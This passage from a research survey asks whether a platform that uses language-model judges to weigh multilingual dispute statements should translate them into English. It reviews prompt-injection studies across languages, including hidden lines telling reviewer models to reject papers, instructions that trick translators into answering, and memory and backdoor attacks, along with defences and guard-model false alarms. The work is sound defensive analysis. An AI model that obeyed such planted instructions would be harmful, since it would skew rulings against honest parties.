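A weighing model reads its operator's instructions as well as the parties' statements, and the two can be in different languages. Zhou and colleagues translated the judges' instructions along with the content, so part of the effect in the prompted judges may come from the instructions. The instructions can't explain the effect in the reward models, which received none.

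Mehrabi and colleagues tested the effect of translating the instructions into the language of the content, using four open models and 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages. Translation raised the average mark given by Gemma 3, a model from Google, by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. For Persian, Gemma's marks rose by 1.25 and Aya's fell by 1.19. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor wording may account for part of these changes. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference for Jev, which judged 89.4% of exam answers correctly with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones.

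In the same study, lower-resource languages did not always get higher marks. With one set of English instructions, they scored 0.13 points higher than English on average. When the prompt told the judge to reason step by step, English scored 0.21 points higher. Most of the texts were not translations of each other, so these gaps also reflect differences in the material. But changing the prompt reversed the order, so a platform can't assume that a language bonus measured with one prompt will hold with another.

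Mehrabi and colleagues also tried translating each text into English before the judge scored it, as a pivot language requires. Of the prompting methods they compared with human ratings, this one agreed with people the least, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the best method. This is weaker evidence against a pivot language than it looks, because much of the comparison asked judges to rate the quality of a translation into an African language, and translating that text back into English removes the errors the judge should notice. A platform needs to understand what the seller claims and has no reason to assess the quality of his Turkish.

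Results from one model rarely carry over to another, yet much of the research relies on a single model. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, found 650 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics that mention language models as judges. Only 33 of them deal with multilingual or low-resource settings, and the survey reports that many of those use a single judge model.

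### One foreign text among English ones

In the studies above, the whole case is in one language, apart from the instructions. A dispute without a pivot language would mix languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), written by two employees of the security company Kontext, tested something closer to that. It studied the guard models that watch over AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. Before each action, the guard reads the user's request and the record of what the agent has done so far, then allows or blocks the action.

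Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 1,220 such actions and translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The rest stayed exactly the same, in English. They ran 19 guards, including one control that never saw the request. Models can change their verdicts over trivial differences, so the researchers also changed only the spaces in the request and subtracted the share of verdicts this flipped.

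Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), translation flipped an extra 1.5% of verdicts in French, 3.1% in Turkish and 4.4% in Amharic. Four of the nine were built specifically to watch agents, and they changed the most, with an extra 6.3% of verdicts flipped in both Swahili and Amharic. Rewording the request in English had less effect. The most capable commercial models shifted by about one percentage point at most.

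Language affected the verdicts on some requests much more than the averages show. On a request for the highest-rated hotel in Paris, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's actions in the English version and 92% in the Turkish version. The 1,220 actions came from only 58 different requests, so a few cases like this have a large influence on the results, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

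Language affected both the number and the kind of errors the guard models made. Every significant rise in missed attacks was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while open guards with 12 to 30 billion mostly blocked more harmless actions. Some guards changed their verdicts most often when the agent's own notes repeated the Turkish request in English, as if the two contradicted each other. A model weighing a Turkish statement alongside English evidence could make the same mistake, but nobody has tested this.

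Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best guard, did not change a single verdict in any of the five languages. But it also gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether, because the record of the agent's actions already contained everything it needed. A model weighing submissions cannot ignore what the seller wrote, so Gemini's steadiness is less reassuring than it seems. Claude Sonnet 5 changed at most 1.1% of its verdicts, and was tested only in German, French and Turkish. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test whether translating the request back into English before the guard read it would help.

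Even here, the user and the record do not present rival claims. In the other studies, the model scores one text at a time or compares two in the same language. None of the experiments described here gives a model two different accounts of the same event, in two languages, and asks which party is right. A team could test whether the language effect decides disputes by keeping the buyer's English statement fixed, supplying the seller's once in Turkish and once in a carefully checked English translation, and counting how many verdicts change. Repeating the test with an English-speaking seller and a Turkish-speaking buyer would show whether the change depends on the language or on the party being the seller.

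## Which attacks translation removes, and which it lets through

The security argument for a pivot language has four premises:

1. The weighing model, or the filters in front of it, are easier to attack in some other languages than in English.
2. Translation turns every submission into English.
3. The attack does not survive translation.
4. The attack does not take over the translator.

If all four were true, a seller would gain nothing by hiding an instruction in his Turkish statement. But each holds for some attacks and models and fails for others. The argument also covers only attacks written in languages other than English. An instruction in the buyer's English statement never passes through the translator, and a Turkish seller can avoid the translator by filing in English.

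### Hidden instructions often work best in English

The claim that English is the safer language came from tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and results from newer models cast doubt on it. In a dispute, prompt injection is the more likely attack, and two experiments have directly compared its success across languages.

Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, used 484 papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. They kept each original and made four more versions, each with a line of white text at the bottom of the first page telling the reviewer to reject the paper and score it low. The line was in English in one version and in machine-translated Japanese, Chinese or Arabic in the others. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, read the first 6,000 characters of every version,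 scored it out of ten and chose a verdict from strong reject to strong accept.

| Language of the hidden line | Average change in score | Verdict changed | Verdict became harsher | Accept became strong reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 98.3% | 88.0% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 37.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% |

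The Arabic line did change the verdict on 37% of the papers, but nearly as many verdicts became more favourable as became harsher, so Llama 3 seems to have reacted to the extra text without following the instruction in it. Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably in Arabic because its training centres on English. They don't report checking the quality of the Arabic, or whether it was extracted intact from the PDF, so a garbled line is another possible explanation.

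The experiment used one model and one instruction. Zhu and colleagues tested instructions planted in conference papers and found that sweeping commands changed GPT-5-mini's ratings only slightly, so the six-point drop probably reflects Llama 3 more than current flagship models. The ordering of the languages is a more useful result than the size of the drop.

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, studied models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They inserted instructions in eight languages into the passages and counted false positives, where the model rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors had.

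| Planted instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 54% |
| Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 51% |
| Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Thai | 22% | 43% |
| Irish | 21% | 31% |
| Swahili | 18% | 35% |

With GPT-OSS, English was by far the best language for the attacker, and instructions in Thai, Irish and Swahili didn't raise the rate. With Qwen, Vietnamese worked as well as English, and Russian worked better. A platform that used GPT-OSS and translated everything into English would move every statement into the language where that model is easiest to manipulate.

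Vo and colleagues tested a filter called PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete planted text before judging. For planted instructions, it reduced false positives to 19–25% with GPT-OSS and 28–30% with Qwen across all eight languages, without translation. The remaining rate was highest in English for both models, so these results don't support translating submissions into English to make filtering work better.

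Other defences do depend on the language. Spotlighting, for example, inserts a marker every few characters into any text a stranger could have written and warns the model about marked text. In the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up words so that the model is less likely to read them as a command. They expect it to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can be a whole word. A platform that relied on spotlighting would have a good reason to translate a Chinese statement before marking it.

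### A translation is not a standard form

Translation from Turkish into English has neither of the properties that make canonicalization work for characters.

No published table lists which Turkish sentences mean the same thing, and people can disagree about which ones do. Even two sentences that any Turkish reader would treat as equivalent could be translated differently, one as "customs held the parcel" and the other as "the parcel got stuck at customs". A filter that searched for the first phrase would miss the second, just as the shop-name filter missed the second way of storing Ç. A single Turkish sentence can also have several correct translations. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", so the translator has to choose, and may choose differently if the surrounding text changes.

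Developers of translation systems make use of this variety. *Command A Translate* (Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry by the AI company Cohere that generated up to 20 translations of each document and kept the one that an automatic quality measure rated highest. The way the system divides a text also affects the translation. Cohere's model scored 56.9 on one quality scale when it translated long stories a paragraph at a time, and 51.9 when it translated each story in a single request. An attacker who can choose the length and layout of his statement therefore has some influence over the English translation.

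Translation doesn't put texts into a fixed form, so a filter placed after the translator can't compare them with a list of banned forms. The filter has to judge what each text means, and it will sometimes be wrong. Translation may still help by reducing the number of languages the filter has to handle.

Nor does the translator process everything, since it skips screenshots and leaves English passages in a Turkish statement alone.

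### What the attack depends on

How well translation defends against an attack depends on why the attack works. Some attacks rely on an unusual language or script. For example, a filter trained on English may pass a harmful sentence in isiZulu because it can't process the language. Translation removes this advantage as long as the translator can handle the language. Look-alike letters call for Unicode normalization, which a system should apply before it translates.

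A translator that handles the language badly may spoil an attack by accident. Marx and Dunaiski held multi-turn conversations with commercial models in four African languages. The average jailbreak rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%, and they conclude that poor translation had been making the attacks less effective. A platform can't count this as protection, because a translator that garbles a dishonest party's instruction will also garble an honest party's account.

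Attacks that mix languages are harder to remove. A seller could write a statement in Turkish and add one line in English addressed to the model. A good translator copies that line because it is already in English. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) treats copying such text as the correct behaviour. Surrounding an English instruction with text in another language also does little to weaken it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant entries in an AI agent's memory, kept the attack text in English inside documents in 20 other languages, and the stronger of its two methods succeeded between 66% and 99.5% of the time on six recent models.

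Attacks found by automated search depend on their exact wording. A program tries thousands of variations until one works, and the resulting string may be partly gibberish. Rewording it should break the attack. Shi and colleagues discuss a single-language version of this defence, in which a second model paraphrases incoming text before the main model reads it. Paraphrasing didn't lower the quality of ordinary answers in their tests, but they warn that it could do so for complicated or detailed text, and a party's account of a dispute is often both.

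They also translated attack texts from English into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. An automated method had found these texts, each aimed at making an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of them, especially those that had worked best. Some of the weaker ones became more successful, most of all in Chinese.

This result is encouraging for a pivot language, but it is not strong evidence. Shi and colleagues say they did not study other languages systematically, and they translated out of English, while a pivot language requires the opposite. The search also selected these texts because they worked in English, so almost any rewording would probably weaken the best of them and strengthen some of the worst. The result may therefore have little to do with translation in particular.

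A related experiment in *AdvBDGen* (2024) tested backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained a model to react to. Triggers built on meaning largely survived translation into French, Russian or Spanish and back.

Finally, an attack may depend only on meaning, as an instruction does, and a more faithful translation preserves such an attack more reliably. The translator can't leave out every sentence that tells somebody to do something, because honest statements often contain such sentences too. The seller may quote the buyer's request to leave the parcel with a neighbour, or end by asking the platform to dismiss the claim.

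Some manipulation contains no instruction. Vo and colleagues also planted the words of the search query in passages that didn't answer it. False positives rose from 22% to between 25% and 31% with GPT-OSS, and from 26% to between 30% and 38% with Qwen, depending on the language. A seller could similarly repeat the platform's criteria for rejecting a refund throughout his statement. PromptArmor mostly failed to recognise the planted queries as an attack. When the team changed it to look for copied queries, it removed nearly all of them but missed some reworded versions. PromptArmor also sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text when a passage contained no clear attack, which in a dispute would damage an honest party's evidence.

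### Activating an instruction that did nothing

The results for Arabic suggest that translation could make some attacks more effective. Llama 3 largely ignored an instruction in Arabic but followed the same instruction in English, and papers lost six points as a result. If a system had translated the Arabic instruction before Llama 3 read it, the model would have received the version it followed.

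This is an untested inference. Neither Theocharopoulos and colleagues nor Vo and colleagues translated the planted lines back into English before the review. But the second study makes the inference more plausible, because GPT-OSS showed the same pattern in three languages. An instruction in Swahili left GPT-OSS's false positive rate slightly below normal, while the English version more than tripled it.

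The attack would work only if the translator rendered the line faithfully, no filter caught it in English, and the weighing model obeyed planted instructions in English. The last condition rules out many of the strongest models. Translation would also make little difference with a model that understands Arabic and English equally well, since it would either obey the line in both languages or resist it in both. The risk is greatest when a platform pairs a good translator with a cheap weighing model.

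Shi and colleagues argue that a model's inability to follow instructions should not be mistaken for security. A platform that left the Arabic untranslated and relied on the model's poor Arabic for protection would lose that protection as soon as it upgraded to a model with better Arabic. Until then, a model that doesn't follow an Arabic instruction may also misinterpret the rest of the statement.

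The experiment would take little effort. A team could translate the Arabic lines into English with several translators, insert the translations into the same 484 papers, and see whether the scores fall.

### The translator as a target

A party can already write whatever he likes in his own statement, but taking over the translator would also give him control over the exact English wording. Translation would normally destroy a string that a search program had found to fool the weighing model, but he could make the translator produce it. The Turkish original could still look harmless to a person who checked it later. If the system sends both parties' texts to the translator in a single request, he might also be able to alter the other side's text.

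Miceli-Barone and Sun tested whether translators do what a text says instead of translating it. They started with questions from TruthfulQA, a public set of general-knowledge questions, because it is easy to tell whether a system has translated a question or answered it. They tested the questions unaltered and in five kinds of attack. One adds a direct instruction to answer the question. Another makes the input look as if the translation has finished and a new task has begun, and a third adds a worked example of the new task. The last two repeat these tricks in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data.

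The team ran the attacks on every system entered in a 2024 machine translation competition, in all its language pairs. Standard quality scores measure how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, so a wrong answer that repeats most of the question can score well. The team therefore added other checks, such as whether the output ends in a question mark, is in the right language, and is closer to a reference translation than to a reference answer. They also used GPT-4o mini to sort the outputs into translations, answers and everything else. The table gives the percentages of translations and answers for three of the attacks.

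| Type of system | No attack | Direct instruction | Faked end of translation | Faked end, JSON with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 92 / 6 | 48 / 46 | 44 / 39 | 47 / 22 |
| Language models tuned for translation | 93 / 6 | 65 / 26 | 52 / 31 | 76 / 10 |
| Commercial online services | 91 / 7 | 76 / 14 | 49 / 32 | 77 / 6 |
| Other or unknown designs | 62 / 6 | 40 / 22 | 18 / 30 | 23 / 14 |

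General models were the most likely to follow a direct instruction instead of translating it. The online services and the tuned models did so less often, but the tuned models, which include older encoder-decoder designs like NLLB, often produced something that was neither a translation nor an answer. That would damage the seller's statement even if the attack failed.

The differences between the types are more reliable than the exact percentages. Under the direct attack, 95% of the tuned models' outputs ended in a question mark, but GPT-4o mini classified 26% of them as answers, so the two checks gave conflicting results for many outputs.

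Most of these tests used English source text, whereas using English as the pivot language requires translation into English. The Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese tests are a little closer to that case, and for these the team wrote each attack once in the source language and once in English. The general models answered the question 23 percentage points less often when the direct instruction was in English, so a party writing in its own language may have an advantage against a general model. Against the online services, English attacks were more damaging overall in all five formats, though only slightly for the direct instruction.

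In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues repeated the direct attack on 11 systems, using 817 English questions to be translated into 20 languages. They counted an output as a failure if it did not end with a question mark. By the same measure, the general models of 2024 had failed on about 38% of questions.

| System | Average failures | Failures into Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.2% | 0.1% |
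| Command A Translate | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| DeepL Pro | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Google Translate | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.2% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 29.5% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 35.5% | 25.3% |

The best general models now do as well on this test as the dedicated services, and the worst do about as badly as the group did a year earlier. The test covers only one simple attack, and GPT-5's developers, who ran it themselves, could have trained the model against it. The low figures show that GPT-5 resists this attack, but a determined party might still find another that works.

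Dedicated translation services can also run on general models. Google moved Google Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, so the 0.9% in the table describes an older version of the service. In February 2026, users found that the new version sometimes answered a question written in Chinese instead of translating it if they added a line in English addressed to the translator. This mixed-language attack worked on translation into English, the direction used when English is the pivot language.

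*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the behaviour and reports that one of the questions got an answer about half the time. Some readers could repeat it on a desktop computer but not on a phone, and others could not repeat it at all, which suggests that Google was running different translators for different users. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* notes that the older Classic mode was unaffected. A platform that buys translation from an outside service may therefore find that the service has replaced a dedicated system with a general model, or has sent two similar statements to different systems.

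Small translation models can fail even without an attack. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gave translation models extra instructions about a text's audience and purpose. With these instructions, a 4-billion-parameter model failed completely on 4.8% to 45.5% of texts, depending on the language, compared with 2.4% to 7.5% without them. In some cases, it answered a question instead of translating it. Models with 12 and 27 billion parameters failed on less than 0.6% of texts with or without the instructions. A platform that asked a very small model to preserve every hedge could therefore get no translation of some submissions.

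Models tuned for translation may resist an attacker's instructions because they respond little to instructions of any kind. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), translation guidelines barely changed the output of Tower, one such model. Those guidelines came from the operator, so the study doesn't show that Tower would also ignore an attacker's instructions. It does suggest that a platform couldn't rely on such a model to follow a request to keep the seller's tone.

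### Containing an instruction and obeying it

A platform that runs its own translator can try to detect an attack while the translator reads the text. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, do this by measuring attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it works. Language models have many components called attention heads, and for each one the team calculates

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

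where $S_{\text{ins}}$ is the attention on the operator's instructions, $S_{\text{data}}$ is the attention on the text to be processed, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 means that the head attends mostly to the operator, and a value near 0 that it attends mostly to the text. From these values, one small statistical model predicts whether the text contains a planted instruction, and another predicts whether the model will obey it. The system blocks a text only if both answers are yes.

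A model often ignores an instruction planted in a text. In a test where the open model Qwen3-8B labeled the sentiment of texts, it obeyed 178 of 500 planted instructions under one weakly worded operator prompt and none under the two strongest. A detector that blocked every text containing an instruction would have rejected all 500 under each prompt. With the strongest prompts, BASIS rejected almost none of the texts that the model could handle. With the two weakest, it rejected about one in ten of them and let through successful attacks in 1.6% and 3.8% of cases. BASIS needs access to the model's internal workings, so a platform can't use it with a translator that it reaches only over the internet.

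Letting through an instruction that the model will ignore makes sense when there is only one model, but it may not when one model translates for another. Even a translator that resists every attack can pass one on. If it ignores an instruction and translates the text correctly, the instruction reaches the weighing model in English, and that model may obey it. The platform would need to check separately whether the weighing model will obey.

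### One model in both roles

Translating the submissions does less to prevent manipulation if the platform uses the same language model to translate them and then to weigh them. A model that is easy to manipulate in Turkish still has to read the Turkish text to translate it, so an attack can work at that step instead.

Translating first may help a little, because translating and weighing are different tasks. While the model is only translating, an instruction to find for the seller has no decision to influence, so an attacker who wants to manipulate that step has to target the translation itself. But if one model does both tasks, he can practise both parts of the attack on the same system. With two different models, he needs a text that gets past the translator in Turkish and also works on the weighing model in English.

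A separate translator helps only if it translates well. DeepSeek V3 often answered questions instead of translating them, so a platform that weighs cases with it would have reason to use something else for translation. A dedicated system like NLLB receives only the text and the source and target languages, so an attacker has no operator's request to override, though such a system may handle unusual input badly.

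Two models can also differ in what they refuse. Shi and colleagues point out that if a paraphrasing model detects an attack and refuses to reword it, the refusal acts as an extra filter. But if the paraphrasing model is stricter than the main model, it will also refuse material that the main model would have handled properly, such as the driver's threat in the seller's statement. Using one model for both jobs avoids this mismatch but removes the extra filter.

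A model that resists an attack on its own can still fail as part of a larger system. Kocmi and colleagues also tested Deep Translation, which runs Command A Translate in several stages and adds no other model. Average failures under the direct attack rose from 0.3% to 4.8%, and in Korean from 2.2% to 53.6%. They attribute the increase to Deep Translation's more complex prompts. A platform that tests its translator and weighing model separately could miss a weakness that appears only when they run together.

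## Reading the translation against reading the original

Security aside, a platform has to consider whether its model handles the seller's original statement or the translation better. An English translation, even an imperfect one, may help a model that reads Turkish poorly, but a model that reads Turkish well has little to gain and could be misled by the translator's mistakes. The platform has to consider this separately for the guard model that screens the statement, since the answer may be different.

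### Translating all, some or none of the text

A system can give the model everything in the party's language (*direct reading*), translate everything into English first (*full translation*), or translate only some parts (*selective translation*). Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) compared the three in *Beyond English*. They divided a request into an instruction, the text to work on, optional worked examples and the answer. Each part can be in English or the original language, so there are 16 combinations with examples and 8 without. A platform that gives its weighing model English instructions and the seller's untranslated Turkish is already using selective translation.

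The comparison covered 35 languages, with about 11 for each of four tasks and 250 items per language. In question answering, the model finds the answer in a passage. In named entity recognition, it lists the people, places and organizations in a text. The summarization task used news articles. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The weighing model may have to do similar work in a dispute, such as finding the date on which the seller posted the coat, summarizing his account, and deciding whether the carrier's receipt supports it.

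This table counts the languages in which GPT-3.5 scored higher with direct reading or with full translation.

| Task | Direct reading better | Full translation better |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 10 | 1 |
| Named entity recognition | 8 | 3 |
| Summarization | 0 | 10 |
| Natural language inference | 2 | 9 |

Full translation did badly at question answering, though the scoring method probably explains part of the gap. In Russian, direct reading scored about 0.65 out of 1 and full translation about 0.17. The model had to answer in words from the passage. After full translation it answered in English, and the system translated that answer back into Russian. The score depended on how many words matched the reference answer, so a correct answer could lose marks for using a different Russian word. A model weighing submissions rarely has to reproduce a party's exact words, so this loss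 matters less in a dispute unless the wording itself is at issue.

Inference is the closest of the four tasks to weighing evidence. Turkish was one of the two languages where direct reading did better than translation on inference, with an accuracy of 0.57 against about 0.53, but with 250 items that gap could easily be chance. Across all the combinations, Mondshine and colleagues found that the language of the text had almost no effect on inference in any language. But keeping the passage in the original helped question answering in all 11 languages. For Turkish summaries, full translation scored as well as any other combination.

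They conclude that selective translation consistently beats the other two methods. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they chose the best of up to 24 combinations after seeing the scores. The best of 24 will usually outscore any single one, even if all are equally good. In seven of the 43 pairings of task and language, direct reading or full translation did as well as the best combination.

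### Which models gain from translation

The benefit of translation depended on the model in an older study, *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and Llama 2 six benchmarks in 24 languages, including maths problems, inference and summarization. They tried five ways of prompting without a separate translator, then translated the questions with NLLB or Google Translate. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the results are more useful for seeing how tasks differ than for predicting what a current model would do. The table gives average scores out of 100.

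| Model and languages | Best without a separate translator | NLLB | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, high-resource | 59.6 | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| ChatGPT, low-resource | 51.1 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| Llama 2, high-resource | 51.3 | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2, low-resource | 36.5 | 48.3 | 54.4 |

Llama 2, whose training was mostly in English, gained 18 points in low-resource languages with Google Translate, while ChatGPT gained less than 2 in high-resource ones. On maths problems in low-resource languages, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 8% to 50%. NLLB, another translator, lowered both models' averages in high-resource languages but raised them in low-resource ones. The study counts a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, so Turkish counts as one.

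On inference alone, ChatGPT scored higher without translation in low-resource languages, 61.8 against 59.1, but only the translated version asked it to reason step by step, which lowered its inference scores. When both versions asked for step-by-step reasoning, ChatGPT scored higher with translation, 59.1 against 53.6.

Many of these benchmarks favour translation because people made them by translating English questions, so translating them back can recover something close to the original wording. The seller's statement was not translated from English, so there is no original English wording to recover.

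Liu and colleagues therefore also tested about 100 real user requests in each of ten languages (fewer in three of them) and used GPT-4o to score the answers. ChatGPT did better with the original text in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, while its results in low-resource languages varied. Llama 2 did better with translation in all ten. GPT-4o classified between 30% and 74% of the requests, depending on the language, as needing local cultural knowledge. One exam question in the study is about a Swahili proverb, and a literal English translation makes it harder. Translation could cause the same problem for a seller who uses a Turkish proverb to explain why he thinks the claim is unfair.

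Translation now helps strong models less. GPT-6.1, for instance, judges exam answers almost the same way in other languages as in English. But none of these benchmarks tests whether a model can apply a refund policy to disputed facts or decide which of two arguments is stronger, so they are only indirect evidence about legal judgment, where a single misread qualification could change the result.

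### Screening a translation

Translation might help a guard model more than the weighing model, because the guard's task is narrower. However, most of the systems below screen for harmful or abusive content, not for instructions planted to influence a ruling. If such an instruction survives translation, a guard that screens for abuse could pass it because the wording is polite. The same guard might block the seller's submission because it quotes the driver's threat.

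Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a guard that translates non-English text into English before checking whether it is safe. A language detector sends English text straight to a safety model and everything else to a translator. If the text mixes languages, the translator handles it piece by piece. The safety model then reads the English, writes a short assessment, labels the text safe or unsafe, and identifies the kind of harm if it is unsafe. The translator is an open model, mBART-50, which the team extended to 132 languages using machine-translated examples.

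To test X-Guard, Upadhayay and Behzadan translated 500 chatbot responses into those languages. X-Guard labelled 97.2% correctly in English but only 70.4% on average across languages. They traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a reference, their translator scored 39.7 in languages that mBART-50 already covered and 19.1 in the languages they added. The test responses were themselves machine translations from English, so some meaning could already have been lost before X-Guard translated them back.

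They also compared X-Guard with the largest version of Llama Guard 3, which reads the original text. In English, X-Guard scored 97.2% and Llama Guard 92.4%. In seven other languages, including German, Hindi and Thai, each guard outscored the other in at least three, and both scored below their English results. X-Guard had a clearer advantage on text that mixed languages. On prompts that placed one question between two harmless ones, X-Guard was right 83% of the time and Llama Guard 62%, though there were only 100 prompts.

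*Translate, then Detect* makes a broader comparison, measuring how likely a classifier is to score a randomly chosen abusive post above a randomly chosen harmless one. In 13 of 16 languages, the best system that translated first beat the best off-the-shelf classifier that read the original. Against classifiers trained on the same kind of posts in the same language, it won in only three of seven languages. The translating systems combined several translators with several English classifiers, so they had more chances to produce a winner. But when the team used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation, translating first still won in 12 of 16 languages.

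A marketplace is unlikely to have a classifier trained on Turkish dispute statements, so the comparison with off-the-shelf classifiers is closer to its situation. The marketplace would also need a translator that doesn't refuse abusive text. *Translate, then Detect* reports that additional training on translation fixed every refusal in a hand-checked sample from Llama 3.1 8B. The training also improved detection in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with more resources.

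### Guards that read the original

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a guard model that detects harmful text in 100 languages without translating it first. They started with XLM-R, a model trained on text in those languages, and translated one set of prompts into all of them. They averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the prompts in each language, then grouped the languages into eight clusters by similarity. They trained the guard on only 13 well-resourced languages, one or two from each cluster. Training on Hindi examples, for instance, lets it recognise harmful text in Marathi.

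Their larger guard averaged between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages, compared with 86.3 in English. This is a much smaller drop than X-Guard's, but the tests were different. The scores use a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and $R$ is the share of harmful texts that the guard catches. Bansal and Mishra used machine-translated test sets for the low-resource languages. On a test built from region-specific material, the larger guard scored only 56.8.

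F1 doesn't measure how many harmless texts a guard blocks. CREST's F1 was about 70 on XSTest, which checks whether a guard overreacts to harmless prompts. A guard could get that score by catching 70% of harmful prompts with 30% of its alarms false, or by catching every harmful prompt with 46% of its alarms false. An honest seller would be much worse off with the second guard.

Matching by meaning is another way to screen the original. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, collected 13,811 known attacks in English. A multilingual model turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for any new text. The filter then calculates

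$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x)^\top c$$

where $f(x)$ represents the new text, $C$ is the set of known attacks and $s(x)$ is the similarity to the closest one. If $s(x)$ reaches a chosen threshold, the filter blocks the text. It needs no translator and no exact match in wording.

The team tested English prompts and translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. With false alarms held to 1%, the filter caught 78.5% to 91.9% of attacks in a set of mostly standard attack templates. It caught only 3.3% to 6.4% in the most varied set and 20% to 26% in a set from the same collection as the list. A dishonest seller who wrote his own instruction might therefore have little trouble getting it past the filter.

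### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm in a dispute can stop the weighing model from reading an honest party's account. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 statements and 50 contain planted instructions. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate will block about 100 honest statements. It will stop 40 attacks if it catches 80% of them, but only two or three if it catches 5%, in which case nearly every statement it blocks is honest. A person could review the blocked statements, but that would cost money and make the affected parties wait.

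False alarms can also be more common in one language than in another. With a looser threshold than in the 1% test, Alanova and colleagues found that their full list flagged 80% of harmless prompts in English. For prompts translated by Google, it flagged 55% in Russian, 52% in Chinese and 46% in Arabic. With a weaker translator, the rates were 44%, 38% and 29%. The known attacks are in English, so English texts and close translations may resemble them more. With this filter, an honest English-speaking buyer would face more false alarms than an Arabic-speaking seller. Translating the seller's statement into English first would probably make their rates more equal, mostly by raising his.

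Other guards make the opposite error. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that one open guard wrongly blocked 34% of harmless actions when the request was in English and 38% when it was in Turkish. They suggest translating the request first as a possible remedy, but did not test it.

### Using a model's English safety training

A platform that runs an open model can instead train it to apply its English safeguards in other languages. If a small model detects a harmful request in a low-resource language but still answers it, the training may mainly need to make the model act on what it detects.

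Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models*, do this with a *soft prompt*, a set of trained numbers that the system places before the user's text. The model doesn't change. During training, they give the model the same requests in English, Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish. They penalize the soft prompt when the model's internal state in one language differs from the average of the others, and when the model doesn't become more likely to refuse harmful requests.

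With an ordinary written safety prompt, the open model OpenChat gave harmful answers to 7 of 100 requests in English and 45 in Irish. With the soft prompt, it gave 3 in English and 4 in Irish. When the team removed the penalty for differences between languages, the Irish figure rose to 33, so most of the improvement in Irish depends on that penalty. The method worked less well on a second set of requests, where OpenChat still gave harmful answers to 33 of 100 in Greek. It also helped in languages outside the training, such as Arabic, where Qwen2.5 7B's harmful answers fell from 28 to 14 out of 315.

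The soft prompt also has drawbacks. Mistral, another open model, fell from 29.6 to 25.2 on a test of general answer quality. Li and colleagues warn that the method could harm models that already have strong safeguards. They also say the method keeps false refusals low, but the general-quality test doesn't measure false refusals directly. A platform would need to count how often the model refused honest statements in each language, because a refusal would exclude a party's statement just as a filter would.

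### When translating first pays

Translation helps when a model loses more by reading the original than it would lose through the translator's mistakes:

$$\text{gain} = (A_{\text{en}} - A_{\text{orig}}) - T$$

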